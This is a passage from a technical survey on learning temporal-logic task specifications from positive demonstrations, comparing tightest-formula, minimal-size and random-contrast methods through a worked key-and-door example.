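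A weighted vote does much better. Every hypothesis starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer that has the most weight behind it. After seeing the demonstration, it removes the hypotheses that reject the demonstrated answer. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the removed weight is at least as large as the added weight. The correct hypothesis always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. With N hypotheses and M mistakes,

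2ᴹ ≤ N, so M ≤ log₂ N.

For the LTLf formulas of size up to six, this allows at most 27 invalid runs, however many situations the agent faces. The agent does not know when it has made its last mistake, and for some tasks even one invalid run is unacceptable. It also needs a correct demonstration after each attempt, and the intended formula must be among the candidates.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, adapt this method to language generation and remove the need for a finite class. If the correct language is number i on an infinite list, their algorithm makes at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) mistakes. For the millionth language, that is at most 60. However, the last mistake may come later. They construct a list on which the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to i for any algorithm that matches earlier guarantees about the time of the last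 mistake. Running such a vote over every formula may also take too long. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) introduces a version of the problem that limits computing time.

The starting situation can also make generation harder. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a variant where the algorithm must complete a string from a given beginning. This is still possible in the limit if every language on the list contains arbitrarily long completions of each beginning. Tasks often violate this condition. Suppose the door opens at the first step, before the agent acts. Under F(key ∧ F door), the agent can still succeed by taking the key and opening the door again. Under the intended formula, the run has already failed. If the agent has learned only to take the key and then open the door, what it has learned doesn't determine whether it should continue.

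When the task is to complete strings, no fixed number of examples is always enough, even with only two candidate languages. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, both languages contain every string that begins with a. Among strings that begin with b, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. If all the examples so far begin with a, the algorithm has no basis for completing a string that begins with b. Similarly, if every demonstration starts in the same kind of building, an agent has no basis for choosing how to act in a different kind.

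A safe set of runs may be enough for generating behavior, but it is not enough for monitoring other agents, because a monitor does not choose the runs it has to judge. In the example about repeated openings, an agent can avoid opening the door twice, but a monitor that sees another agent open it twice has to decide whether that run is valid.

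## How do algorithms find the tightest formula of limited size?

With successes alone, it is not enough to prefer small formulas or to prefer strong ones. The standard solution combines the two preferences by fixing a limit n on size and then looking for a tightest formula within it. A formula is tightest if it is consistent with the demonstrations and no other consistent formula within the limit is stronger. This method applies the subset principle to a finite class of formulas. In the key-and-door example, a limit of six excludes the formula that spells out both demonstrations, which has 14 distinct subformulas.

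### Limiting the states of an automaton

Avellaneda and Petrenko, in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019), applied the idea to deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA reads a trace step by step, moving to a definite next state each time, and accepts the trace if it stops in an accepting state. Its size is its number of states. Avellaneda and Petrenko rank DFAs by inclusion of their languages and use the maximum number of states to control how closely the result approximates the data. These two changes make DFAs identifiable in the limit from positive examples.

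*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2026) describes an algorithm that calls a SAT solver repeatedly. The solver looks for a DFA with at most n states that accepts every demonstration and rejects every trace in a second set, which starts empty. If the candidate is not a tightest one, the algorithm adds to the second set a trace that shows this, then runs the solver again.

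Roy and colleagues object that many of the intermediate candidates are no stronger than their predecessors. Their own algorithm starts with the one-state DFA that accepts everything and uses the solver to search directly for a DFA whose language is a proper subset of the current one's. It repeats this until no such DFA exists, at which point the current DFA is a tightest one. To encode inclusion, they track every pair of states that the old and new DFAs can reach on the same trace, and require the new one to reject wherever the old one does. To make the inclusion proper, the solver must also find a trace of at most n² steps that the old DFA accepts and the new one rejects.

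They compared the two algorithms on 28 random DFAs with two to ten states, using 1,000 accepted traces from each. On average, the new algorithm needed 0.14 times as many iterations but took about as long (1.09 times the running time). The comparison did not measure how often either algorithm recovered the DFA that produced the traces.

A tightest DFA can impose a strange rule. Suppose the limit is two states and the demonstrations are (key, –, door) and (–, key, door). One consistent DFA accepts every trace that ends with the door. Another accepts only traces that end with an odd number of doors in a row. The second DFA is stronger, and no consistent two-state DFA is stronger still, so it is a tightest one. However, it rejects the valid run (key, door, door), even though neither demonstration shows whether the door may open twice in a row.

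No LTLf formula expresses this rule. Roy (2024), in *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*, notes that this kind of temporal logic cannot express any property that involves counting modulo a number, the simplest being whether a count is odd or even. A learner that must return a formula therefore can't simply learn a DFA and translate it.

### Two conditions and a loop

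For formulas, Roy and colleagues take a set of demonstrations and a limit n, and ask for a formula φ that meets two conditions:

1. Every demonstration satisfies φ, and φ has size at most n.
2. For every formula φ′ that meets condition 1, φ′ ↛ φ or φ → φ′.

The arrow means that every trace satisfying the formula on the left also satisfies the one on the right. Under condition 2, any consistent formula that implies φ must be equivalent to φ, but φ need not imply the other consistent formulas.

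The DFA algorithm doesn't carry over directly, because checking implication between LTLf formulas is harder than checking inclusion between DFAs. "Every trace that satisfies φ′ satisfies φ" is a claim about all traces, and Roy and colleagues have no compact way to write it as a constraint for the solver. "Some trace satisfies φ but not φ′" is easier, since the solver can search for one such trace. Their semi-symbolic algorithm gives the solver this easier constraint and checks the other claim separately:

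1. Start with φ = true and an empty set N of traces.
2. Ask the solver for a formula φ′ of size at most n that accepts every demonstration, rejects every trace in N, and rejects at least one trace that φ accepts.
3. If there is no such formula, return φ.
4. If φ′ implies φ, then φ′ is stronger, so it replaces φ.
5. Otherwise, find a trace that φ′ accepts and φ rejects, and add it to N.
6. Go back to step 2.

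Step 5 of the original listing has the trace the wrong way round, with φ accepting it and φ′ rejecting it. Adding that trace to N would not stop the solver from returning φ′ again. Roy's later thesis gives the correct direction.

The solver represents a candidate formula much as in Neider and Gavran's algorithm. One group of variables records which operator is at each position in the formula and which subformulas it applies to. Another records whether each subformula is true at each step of each trace. The trace that separates φ from φ′ is unknown, so the solver also needs variables for its steps, which requires a limit K on the trace's length.

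The limit K = 2^(2^(n+1)) is certain to suffice. For n = 10, this is 2²⁰⁴⁸, a number with 617 digits. Roy and colleagues used K = 8 in their tests and acknowledge that the algorithm no longer solves the problem as stated with this limit. The loop can stop without finding a stronger formula if that formula differs from φ only on traces longer than eight steps.

Their counterexample-guided algorithm avoids the problem by leaving φ out of the solver's constraints. The solver receives the demonstrations, the set N and a list of discarded formulas, and returns any formula φ′ that fits. A separate check then compares φ′ with φ:

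- If they are equivalent, φ′ goes on the discard list.
- If φ′ is stronger, it replaces φ. A trace that the old formula accepts and φ′ rejects goes into N, which eliminates the old formula and everything weaker.
- Otherwise, a trace that φ′ accepts and φ rejects goes into N, which eliminates φ′.

Both algorithms terminate because only finitely many formulas fit within the size limit. Roy and colleagues prove that each returns a tightest formula, provided the semi-symbolic algorithm uses the full value of K.

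### What the traces in N mean

The loop constructs the runs in the set N to compare two formulas. Roy and colleagues call these runs negative examples, but nobody has observed them or judged them to be failures, and some may be good ways to do the task.

Suppose the size limit is six. From `true`, the semi-symbolic loop might move to F door and then to X X door. The solver may next return F key, since (–, –, door) satisfies X X door but not F key. F key does not imply X X door, so the loop needs a trace that satisfies F key but not X X door, such as (key, door, –), which is a valid run of the task.

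The algorithm still finds a tightest formula. The current φ rejects every trace in N, so any formula stronger than φ rejects them too, and N never eliminates a formula that could improve on φ. However, N can eliminate formulas that are neither stronger nor weaker than φ. The intended formula accepts (key, door, –), so once that trace is in N, the solver can't return the intended formula.

Whether this happens depends on the order in which the solver returns its candidates. If it had returned the intended formula before X X door, the loop would have adopted that formula and then searched for a stronger one. None of this is evidence about the task. Anyone who uses negative examples as evidence needs some reason to think that the runs really are failures.

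### How well the learned formulas match

To test the two algorithms, Roy and colleagues took 12 patterns that are common in specifications, such as "p never happens" or "once q happens, p never does". For each pattern, they generated 10,000 ten-step traces that satisfied it. They set n = 10 and allowed 1,000 seconds. Both algorithms started with formulas of size one and worked up, and both added a demonstration to the solver's constraints only when the current formula rejected it.

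The semi-symbolic algorithm was 173.9% faster on average. It returned a formula at least as specific as the true pattern (one that implies the pattern) in five of the 12 cases, compared with three for the counterexample-guided algorithm.

This measure counts a formula that is much too narrow as equal to an exact recovery, so even a formula that accepted only the 10,000 training traces would pass. The published counts do not separate exact recoveries from overly narrow formulas, so we cannot tell from them how often either algorithm found the right formula.

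The failures are also hard to interpret. Two of the 12 patterns, as printed, have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, so neither is within a limit of ten unless it has a much shorter equivalent. The time limit and the choice of K = 8 could explain other failures. Even a perfect search could fail the test when the true pattern is within the limit, because a tightest formula does not necessarily imply every other formula that fits the demonstrations.

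For example, X X door is a tightest formula at a size limit of three, because no consistent formula within that limit is stronger. It accepts nine traces, of which four are valid runs and five are failures, including (door, key, door). It also rejects two valid runs, (key, door, –) and (key, door, key). The formula is therefore both too broad and too narrow, but it would count as a failure on Roy and colleagues' measure only because it is too broad.

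They also ran both algorithms on 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, sorted into three clusters, with no true formula to compare the results against. One result was that the drone either glides all the time or never does. Another, reported in Roy's thesis, was that once the battery is low it stays low. This may well be true, but it describes how the battery behaves rather than the drone's task.

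### Several tightest formulas

Roy and colleagues note that several formulas can meet both conditions, and they aim to return only one. In the key-and-door example, this already happens at a limit of two, where F key, F door and ¬door all fit and none of them implies another:

- (door, key, –) satisfies F key and F door but not ¬door.
- (key, –, –) satisfies F key and ¬door but not F door.
- (–, –, door) satisfies F door and ¬door but not F key.

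No stronger formula of size two fits, so all three are tightest formulas. If the loop adopts F door first, it can add (key, –, –) to N, and this one trace eliminates both F key and ¬door. If the solver had returned F key first, the trace (–, –, door) would have eliminated F door and ¬door. A user who sees only the result cannot tell that two other formulas were equally justified.

Larger limits don't remove the problem. The formula X X door ∧ F key has size six, fits both demonstrations, and rejects the valid run (key, door, –). Either it is a tightest formula at that limit, or some tightest formula is stronger and also rejects that run. At least one tightest formula of size at most six therefore differs from the intended formula.

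One could choose among tightest answers by counting the traces each accepts, as Bordais and Neider do for DFAs. They look for a consistent DFA with at most n states that accepts the fewest traces of length up to 2n − 2, and they prove that it is always a tightest one. The proof uses the fact that two DFAs of this size with different languages disagree on some trace of at most that length. Suppose a DFA A has the lowest count, but another consistent DFA within the size limit, B, is stronger. B accepts nothing that A rejects, so A must accept the short trace on which they disagree, and B must reject it. Then B has a lower count than A, which is a contradiction.

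For the two-state DFAs discussed above, the relevant length is two. The DFA that accepts traces ending with the door accepts four traces of length two or less. The DFA that requires an odd number of doors accepts three, because it rejects (door, door).

Counting also gives a better bound on the number of solver calls. The best known bound for Roy and colleagues' DFA algorithm is exponential in n, while a binary search over counts needs at most (2n − 1) log₂ m calls, where m is the number of possible steps. For ten states and three possible steps, that is about 30. Each call can still be slow, since Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether some DFA within the limit has a count of at most k is NP-complete. In their experiments, the method did worse than Roy and colleagues' algorithm, though they report promising results from using a fast approximate version to give that algorithm a better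 starting point.

Accepting fewer traces is weak evidence that a formula is right. Among the three tightest formulas of size two, ¬door accepts 18 of the three-step traces, while F key and F door accept 19 each. Choosing the formula with the lowest count would therefore select ¬door, the only one of the three that a run can satisfy by doing nothing.

### Limiting the parts instead of the whole

If F key, F door and ¬door all fit, so does the formula that joins them with "and". It accepts seven traces: the six valid runs and (–, door, key). This formula is much closer to the task than any of its parts, but its size is seven, so a limit of two excludes it. A learner could instead apply the limit to each part and join every part that fits. The answer would then be unique, because only one set contains all the parts that fit and no others.

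| Rule on three-step traces | Traces accepted | Valid runs accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| F key | 19 | 6 |
| F door | 19 | 6 |
| ¬door | 18 | 6 |
| every consistent formula of size up to two, joined | 7 | 6 |
| X X door | 9 | 4 |
| every consistent formula of size up to three, joined | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows the effect of raising the limit from two to three. This adds parts such as X X door and X ¬door, which hold in both demonstrations by coincidence. The joined formula then accepts only the two demonstrations and (key, key, door).

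Ehlers and colleagues apply this kind of limit to universal very-weak automata, which read infinite traces. These automata can be broken down into chains of states, each describing one way to fail. A chain specifies what may happen while the automaton stays in a state and what moves it to the next. A trace fails if it can bring the automaton to the last state of some chain and keep it there forever.

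The rule G(key → F door), for example, needs a chain of two states. The automaton can stay in its first state at any step, and it can move to the second on a step with the key and no door. It can stay in the second state as long as the door stays shut. If someone takes the key and the door never opens afterwards, the automaton can stay there forever, so it rejects the trace.

Ehlers and colleagues call an automaton n-tight if it accepts every demonstration, has no chain longer than n, and no other such automaton accepts a proper subset of its traces. They prove that all n-tight automata for a given set of demonstrations have the same language:

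1. Collect every chain of at most n states that rejects none of the demonstrations. There are finitely many.
2. Merge them into one automaton, which accepts a trace only if no chain rejects it. It accepts every demonstration, and merging does not lengthen any chain.
3. Take any other consistent automaton within the limit. Its chains have at most n states and reject no demonstration, so they are all in the collection already.
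4. The merged automaton therefore rejects everything that the other one rejects, and its language lies inside the other's.

Step 2 of the argument fails for formulas of limited size, because joining two formulas makes a larger one. It also fails for DFAs with a limited number of states. Ehlers and colleagues point out that Avellaneda and Petrenko's answer is not unique for a given n.

*Temporal depth*, which *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses alongside size, is the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. Joining formulas with "and" doesn't increase depth, so limiting depth alone would also give a unique answer. But joining them with "or" doesn't increase depth either. On three-step traces, a formula of depth one can describe (key, –, door) exactly by requiring the key at the first step, neither key nor door at the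 second, and the door at some point. The same works for the other demonstration, so the unique tightest formula would just list the two. With a limit on the length of chains, "and" doesn't count toward the limit either, but the automaton can't list just any set of runs.

### What the bus test shows about data

Even short chains are too numerous to check one by one. If m different things can happen at each step, the number of chains of length n can approach 2^(m(2n−1)). Ehlers and colleagues narrow the search by using the fact that a chain rejects more traces if more steps allow the automaton to wait or move on. They search only for the strongest chains that reject no demonstration, then merge these and simplify the result.

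The method was tested on ten properties from AMBA, an industrial standard for connecting components on a chip. One property says that whenever a holds, b must hold now or later. For each property, 50,000 random infinite traces satisfying that property were generated, each with a short beginning followed by a short loop that repeats forever. At the right chain length, the method learned the correct language for all ten properties, and the automata had as few states as possible.

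Nine of the properties need chains of two states, and one needs three. Limiting that one to two states gave a result that was too permissive. When the limit was larger than necessary, the result was still correct if the search finished, but the search could take far longer. One property with three propositions took 0.6 seconds at length two and 119 seconds at length three. Another, with four propositions, took less than a second at length two and did not finish within ten minutes at length three.

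The method needs several thousand examples to work well. With few examples, a great many chains reject none of them, so the automaton becomes large and the search often runs out of time. The test traces also came from a random generator without systematic bias, which eventually produced every kind of short valid trace. Ehlers and colleagues' guarantee that the method converges on the right language requires every valid trace to have some chance of appearing. Learning from two demonstrations by one person, or from two thousand by a person who always picks up the key first, is much harder than the case they tested.

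They leave the choice of n to the user, and suggest as one strategy starting with a small n and raising it until the automaton stops changing. This seems reasonable with 50,000 varied traces. With two demonstrations, raising n is likely to keep adding coincidences, much as in the table, and the automaton may keep changing until it accepts little besides those two demonstrations.

Roy and colleagues note another limitation, which is that these automata cannot express everything LTL can. Ehlers and colleagues had already said that the automata cover the vast majority of specifications found in case studies. Their implementation also requires infinite traces, though they describe a fairly simple way to adapt it to finite ones.

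### Tight numbers

Many specifications contain numbers, such as a maximum speed or a deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses these by comparing measured quantities with thresholds and attaching time limits to the temporal operators, as in "for the next ten seconds, the speed stays below three".

*TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019) learns such formulas from positive examples only. The user supplies the traces and a template, which is a formula with some thresholds or time limits left blank, and the program finds values for the blanks.

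If a robot's highest recorded speed is 2.9, then the formula "the speed stays below c" fits for every c above 2.9. STL has a standard measure, robustness, of how wide a margin a trace satisfies a formula by, but a learner that maximised it would choose the largest c available. A tightness score must instead favour values of c for which the traces only just satisfy the formula, and still penalise values for which some trace violates it.

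According to Susmit Jha's own page on the work, TeLEx's score is smooth, with no jumps or corners, so the program can improve the formula's numbers by following the score's slope. This made it 30 to 100 times faster than methods that search without slopes. The same page describes an extension that also builds the formula's structure by combining simple formulas into more complex ones.

A template with one unknown threshold has an obvious tightest value, but a template with two unknowns can again have several. Suppose a robot's distance from its base is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres at successive seconds, and the template is "for the first T seconds, the distance is at most c". A limit of 2 metres over the first two readings and a limit of 5 metres over all five both fit. Neither formula implies the other, and lowering either limit would make its formula reject the demonstration. A tightness score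 can still rank the two formulas, but the ranking comes from the choice of score rather than from the demonstration.

The choice of template matters as much as the numbers fitted to it. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applies TeLEx to 20 trajectories along a corridor with an obstacle, ten passing on each side. The templates had to be written by hand, and the paper tries three. One bounds the sideways position for the whole run, another puts a box around the whole run, and the last uses two boxes, one for each part of the run. A box that contains the trajectories on both sides of an obstacle also contains the space between them, so a template made of such boxes accepts a robot that drives into the obstacle, however tightly TeLEx fits the numbers.

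## Does the smallest consistent formula recover the task?

The tightness methods use formula size only as a limit. Learners that also have failed runs usually minimise it, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

### Searching by size

Neider and Gavran's algorithm tries formula sizes in increasing order and returns the first formula that fits. It represents a formula of size n as n numbered places. Place 1 holds a proposition, and each later place holds either a proposition or one of eight operators, with pointers to the one or two earlier places that the operator applies to. A SAT solver fills in the places so that the whole formula is true of every success and false of every failure.

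Suppose the learner has the two key-and-door demonstrations and two failures, (door, key, door) and (key, –, –). Between them, these failures rule out all six of the weaker rivals listed earlier, from F(key ∧ F door) to true. No formula of size three or less fits all four traces, but this one has size four and does:

¬door ∧ F door.

The smallest consistent formula requires the door to stay shut at the first step and open later. It accepts all six valid runs, but also four traces in which the door opens before anyone has taken the key, such as (–, door, –). The search stops at size four, so it never reaches the intended formula, which has size six.

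Neider and Gavran prefer small formulas for two reasons. They believe that small formulas are easier for people to understand. Preferring small formulas also avoids overfitting, since a learner could otherwise list every difference between the successes and the failures. Neither reason implies that the demonstrator's task has a short description. Formulas with different meanings can also tie for smallest, though a user can ask the algorithm for more formulas that fit.

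### What the Occam bound promises

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly smallest hypothesis that fits the observations is also a PAC learner, meaning its answers are probably approximately correct. This result seems to support choosing the smallest consistent formula more strongly.

The simplest version of the argument is for a finite hypothesis class H. Suppose that every example is an independent draw from a fixed distribution and has the correct label. If a formula would misclassify more than a fraction ε of new examples, the chance that it fits m examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that at least one such formula in H fits them all is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is no more than δ if

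m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

To apply this to formulas of size up to five, we need to bound their number. With two propositions and eight operators, each of the five places has ten possible labels and two pointers, and each pointer has at most five values. Each place therefore has at most 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 options, so |H| is at most 250⁵, or about 10¹². With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound on examples is (27.6 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 612. After that many labelled runs, we can be 95% confident that every formula in the class that fits them misclassifies at most 5% of new runs.

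The bound applies to every formula in H that fits, including the largest. It depends on the number of hypotheses, not their simplicity. For instance, if H contained all 2²⁷ sets of three-step traces, including those that only long formulas can describe, the bound would be 435 examples, which is lower than the bound for the short formulas.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, discuss the philosopher Daniel Herrmann's argument that a learner restricted to the most complex hypotheses would do just as well as one restricted to equally many simple ones. They reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, and that such a learner has no guarantee that its class contains the right answer. But they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978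 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and Keinath-Esmail (2023) strengthened it in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. For many classes, if any method can PAC-learn the class, so can one that favours short hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis take this as a practical reason to favour short hypotheses when little else is known. Complexity can't go below zero, so a learner can start with the lowest complexity limit and raise it until the class includes the right hypothesis. Neider and Gavran's search works similarly, but it stops at the first formula that fits, which may be before it reaches the right one.

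When every example is a success, the bound still holds but is useless, because it only limits errors on the distribution the examples came from. The formulas `true` and `F door` both have zero error on that distribution, so a learner could return either one after 612 demonstrations, or after none, and satisfy the guarantee.

Adding failures makes the bound informative about prediction, but a formula can predict well without being the intended one. F(key ∧ F door) and the intended formula disagree only on (door, key, door). If all 27 traces are equally likely, F(key ∧ F door) has an error rate of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is within the 5% that the bound allows. In that case, 612 examples would almost certainly include (door, key, door), but if that trace occurs only once in a thousand runs, there is a 54% chance that they omit it.

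Setting ε to 0.001 raises the bound to roughly 22,000 labelled runs for formulas of size up to six, of which there are at most about 190 million. Even then, an error that is rare in the data can become common in use. An agent that plans with F(key ∧ F door) chooses its own runs, and if it often starts where the door is already opening, it may regularly produce (door, key, door).

### Smallest in which language?

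Suppose someone correctly labels 26 of the 27 traces and leaves out only (door, key, door). The labels then fit both the set of six valid runs and the set that adds the missing trace. With Neider and Gavran's operators, the smallest formula that accepts only the valid runs has size six, but F(key ∧ F door), which also accepts the missing trace, has size five. The minimal learner therefore wrongly accepts the missing trace. Labelling that trace a failure would correct the error.

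The difference between five and six depends on which operators the language has. "Not before" takes two operators here, ¬ and U, but another language could have a single operator for it. The table shows how the two formulas compare under different conventions.

| How size is counted | F(key ∧ F door) | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| distinct subformulas, usual operators | 5 | 6 |
| every node of the syntax tree, usual operators | 5 | 7 |
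| distinct subformulas, with an operator for "no x before y" | 5 | 5 |
| distinct subformulas, with an operator for "x happens, but not before y" | 5 | 3 |

The two formulas tie under the third convention, and the intended formula is smaller under the fourth, even though the traces and the task are the same in every row. Someone designing a language for tasks where order matters would probably include such an operator, much as Shah and colleagues include an ordering template. Preferring small formulas in effect means preferring tasks that the language's designers made easy to express.

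The second row uses the definition of size in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, which counts every node of the tree, so both mentions of the door in the intended formula count. The choice of definition can also break ties. The formula X X door ∧ F key, which wrongly rejects (key, door, –), has six distinct subformulas, as many as the intended formula. Counting nodes leaves it at six but raises the intended formula to seven. According to Neider and Roy, the tree can have exponentially more nodes than there are distinct subformulas.

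The choice of propositions matters too. Neider and Gavran used their algorithm to explain why three computers running an election protocol sometimes commit to different leaders. They gave it 20 orderings of events from a run that ended in disagreement, as positive examples, and 20 from a run that ended in agreement. It returned

¬recv(2,1) U comm(1),

which says that computer 1 committed to a leader before it received any message from computer 2. This was the relevant difference between the two runs. However, they had deliberately made the propositions record only that a computer committed, and not to which leader. Otherwise, they explain, the result might just have stated the obvious, that computers 1 and 2 chose different leaders.

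### Do minimal learners find known formulas?

One can test recovery by choosing a formula, generating labelled traces from it, and comparing the formula learned from them with the original. The outcome depends on the method of comparison. The formula ¬door U (key ∧ F door) is written differently from the intended formula but accepts exactly the same traces, so it would fail a test for identical syntax and pass a test for equivalence. F(key ∧ F door) fails both tests but classifies 26 of the 27 traces correctly, which would give it an accuracy of 96%.

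Neider and Gavran generated 192 samples from common specification patterns, such as "p never happens", and added a proposition unrelated to the pattern. Each sample has between 5 and 500 traces of ten steps, so its size, which the paper defines as the total length of its traces, is between 50 and 5,000. They mainly evaluated speed and formula size. The search for a smallest formula often ran out of time on samples larger than about 2,000, so they also tested a faster method, which runs the search on small subsets of the data and combines the results in a decision tree. They noticed that one of the formulas from the subsets was often the original formula.

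This is encouraging because it suggests a few random examples can be enough for a simple pattern. But "often" does not specify a rate, and finding the right formula among those used in a decision tree is easier than returning it as the answer.

The much larger benchmark in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* has 15,595 tasks, each with 5, 20 or 100 traces per class and 16, 32 or 64 steps per trace. The paper's learner, Bolt, searches exhaustively for formulas up to a chosen size, typically about eight, then combines those it has found using "and" and "or". Bolt solved 14,374 of the tasks within a minute each, compared with 11,468 for Scarlet, the leading earlier tool that doesn't need a graphics processor. A task counts as solved if the learned formula separates the given traces, and the learners are also compared on time and formula size. A formula that separates five successes from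 five failures and is shorter than the original counts as a good result, even if it describes a different task.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) compares learned formulas with known ones. It addresses faulty recording, such as a sensor that misses an event. Its learner groups each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most k places. It then searches for a smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one trace from each group, apart from a tolerated share of groups. The paper compares this learner with Flie, an existing minimal-formula learner, and with a version of Flie that lets the user specify which propositions the formula must mention. The paper's learner also has this option.

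Six of their ten tests use common patterns. The table shows what their learner returned, with size counted in distinct subformulas.

| Original formula | Size | Learned formula | Size | Learned formula is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(q → G p) | 5 | G(q → p) | 4 | weaker |
| F q → (¬p U q) | 6 | ¬p U q | 4 | stronger |
| G ¬p | 3 | ¬p | 2 | weaker |
| (G ¬p) ∨ F(p ∧ F q) | 8 | (q → p) U p | 4 | neither |
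| F p | 2 | p | 1 | stronger |
| F q → (p U q) | 5 | p U q | 3 | stronger |

All six learned formulas are smaller than the originals, and none is equivalent to its original. Leaving out part of a formula can make it weaker or stronger, depending on the part. The learned formula ¬p is weaker than its original because it forbids p only at the first step, while the original forbids it throughout. The learned formula p is stronger because it requires p at the first step, while the original allows it at any step.

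The other four tests use an air-conditioning controller with the rule "if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step". In three of the four, Fahim and colleagues' learner returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This formula omits the temperature and, as they acknowledge, reverses the direction of the rule. Across all ten tests, none of the 30 formulas from the three learners is equivalent to the original.

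These tests do not isolate the effect of minimising size, because the recordings were deliberately corrupted and the learners were allowed to misclassify between 14% and 25% of the data. This tolerance makes it easier for a formula that is too small to pass. Fahim and colleagues argue that their results are closer to the originals than Flie's, but they judged this by reading the formulas. In one case, the modified Flie returned (p → q) U q and their learner returned ¬p U q, which are equivalent. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to develop a formal measure of distance.

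### Size as a default

One argument for minimality is that a learner needs some preference among formulas even when it has failures. If the labelled traces can have any length, the formula "the intended formula holds, or the run is longer than any run labelled so far" fits every label. After more traces are added, another formula of this kind will fit them too. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is general. With two or more propositions, if the language includes the until operator U, some formulas have no finite set of labelled traces that rules out every alternative.

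A preference for small formulas solves this problem. Expressing "longer than n steps" takes a formula whose size grows with n, so once the labelled traces are long enough, these alternatives are larger than the intended formula. Only finitely many formulas are no larger than the intended one, so a finite set of labelled traces can rule out those with a different meaning. The smallest consistent formula is then equivalent to the intended one, and adding more correctly labelled traces cannot change that. Ten Cate and colleagues call such a set a characteristic sample, and prove that there is a learner for which every LTL formula has one.

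This makes minimality a usable default, but only if the sample includes the right failed runs. For a learner that minimises size, a characteristic sample for the intended formula must include a failed run in which the door opens before the key is taken and again afterwards, such as (door, key, door). No other kind of trace can rule out F(key ∧ F door) while fitting the intended formula. Someone who already knows the intended formula can supply such a run, but a set of runs that failed for other reasons may not contain one. Characteristic samples can also be very large. The bound that ten Cate and colleagues obtain by translating formulas into automata is doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

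Without failed demonstrations, something else has to prevent the learner from returning a formula that is too weak. A preference for the tightest formula within a size limit can do this, and so can an assumption that the demonstrator avoids unnecessary effort. Size can then help choose among the remaining formulas.

The user can also restrict the form of the answer. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. Given a record of a successful run, Flie may return a formula that requires only that process 0 start at its first line. Every run starts there, so further successes may not change the answer. The paper's tool, ATLAS, lets the user ask for a rule of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and mentions the two "using the resource" propositions as much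 as possible. ATLAS then returns the rule that the two processes never use the resource at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example where formula size cannot decide between two rules. The failure is a run in which both processes wait forever. Two of the rules that exclude it are "whenever process 0 waits, it later returns to its first line" and "whenever process 0 waits, it later gets the resource", and both have size five. Zhang and colleagues consider the second more intuitive. ATLAS returns it if the user adds that the later event must come after the wait in the program's order. In both examples, the user must already know a good deal about the answer.

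## Where can negative examples come from?

When nobody demonstrates a failure, a learner can generate its own runs and treat them as failures. Roy and colleagues' algorithms also generate traces for a formula to reject, but only to compare formulas. A generated run is evidence about the task only if it is likely to be a failure.

### Random behaviour as a contrast

An agent that picks its actions at random will usually fail at a task. A formula that describes the task should therefore accept the demonstrations and reject most random runs. The formula `true` accepts every run, so it does not distinguish the demonstrations from random runs.

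In the key-and-door example, suppose a random actor chooses "key", "door" or neither with equal probability at each step. All 27 traces are then equally likely, and 6 of them are valid, so 22% of random runs are successes. If a learner labels five random runs as failures, the chance that at least one is really a success is

1 − (21/27)⁵ ≈ 72%.

A learner that must reject all five runs would then discard the intended formula. With 20 random runs, the chance of this is over 99%. The learner could leave out random runs that match a demonstration, but the chance for five runs would only fall to 55%, because four valid traces are still undemonstrated.

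Most random failures also do little to separate similar formulas. Only (door, key, door) separates F(key ∧ F door) from the intended formula, and there is only about a 6% chance that five random runs include it without also including a valid run. Mislabelling is rarer in harder tasks. If a random actor succeeds once in a thousand runs, five random runs contain a success only 0.5% of the time. But a random actor will probably also produce fewer near misses there.

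Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, compare the demonstrations with random behaviour, but they don't require a formula to reject any particular random run. They define a run's violation cost as the smallest number of time steps one would have to skip for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A formula's score is the total violation cost of the demonstrations minus the cost expected from the same number of random runs, and lower scores are better.

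A simpler cost would be 0 for a run that satisfies the formula and 1 for a run that violates it. Kasenberg and Scheutz reject this cost because it treats a run that nearly always keeps a rule the same as one that never does, but it makes the effect easy to calculate. With the two key-and-door demonstrations, `true` scores 0, `F door` scores −2 × 8/27 = −0.59, and the intended formula scores −2 × 21/27 = −1.56. The intended formula does well even though random runs sometimes satisfy it, but the formula that just lists the two demonstrations does better, at −2 × 25/27 = −1.85.

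To discourage such formulas, Kasenberg and Scheutz also minimise the number of symbols, and keep only the formulas that no other formula beats on both objectives. In this example, that would eliminate the intended formula, which has seven symbols and rejects 21 of the 27 traces. The formula X X door ∧ F key also fits both demonstrations, but it has six symbols and rejects 22 traces.

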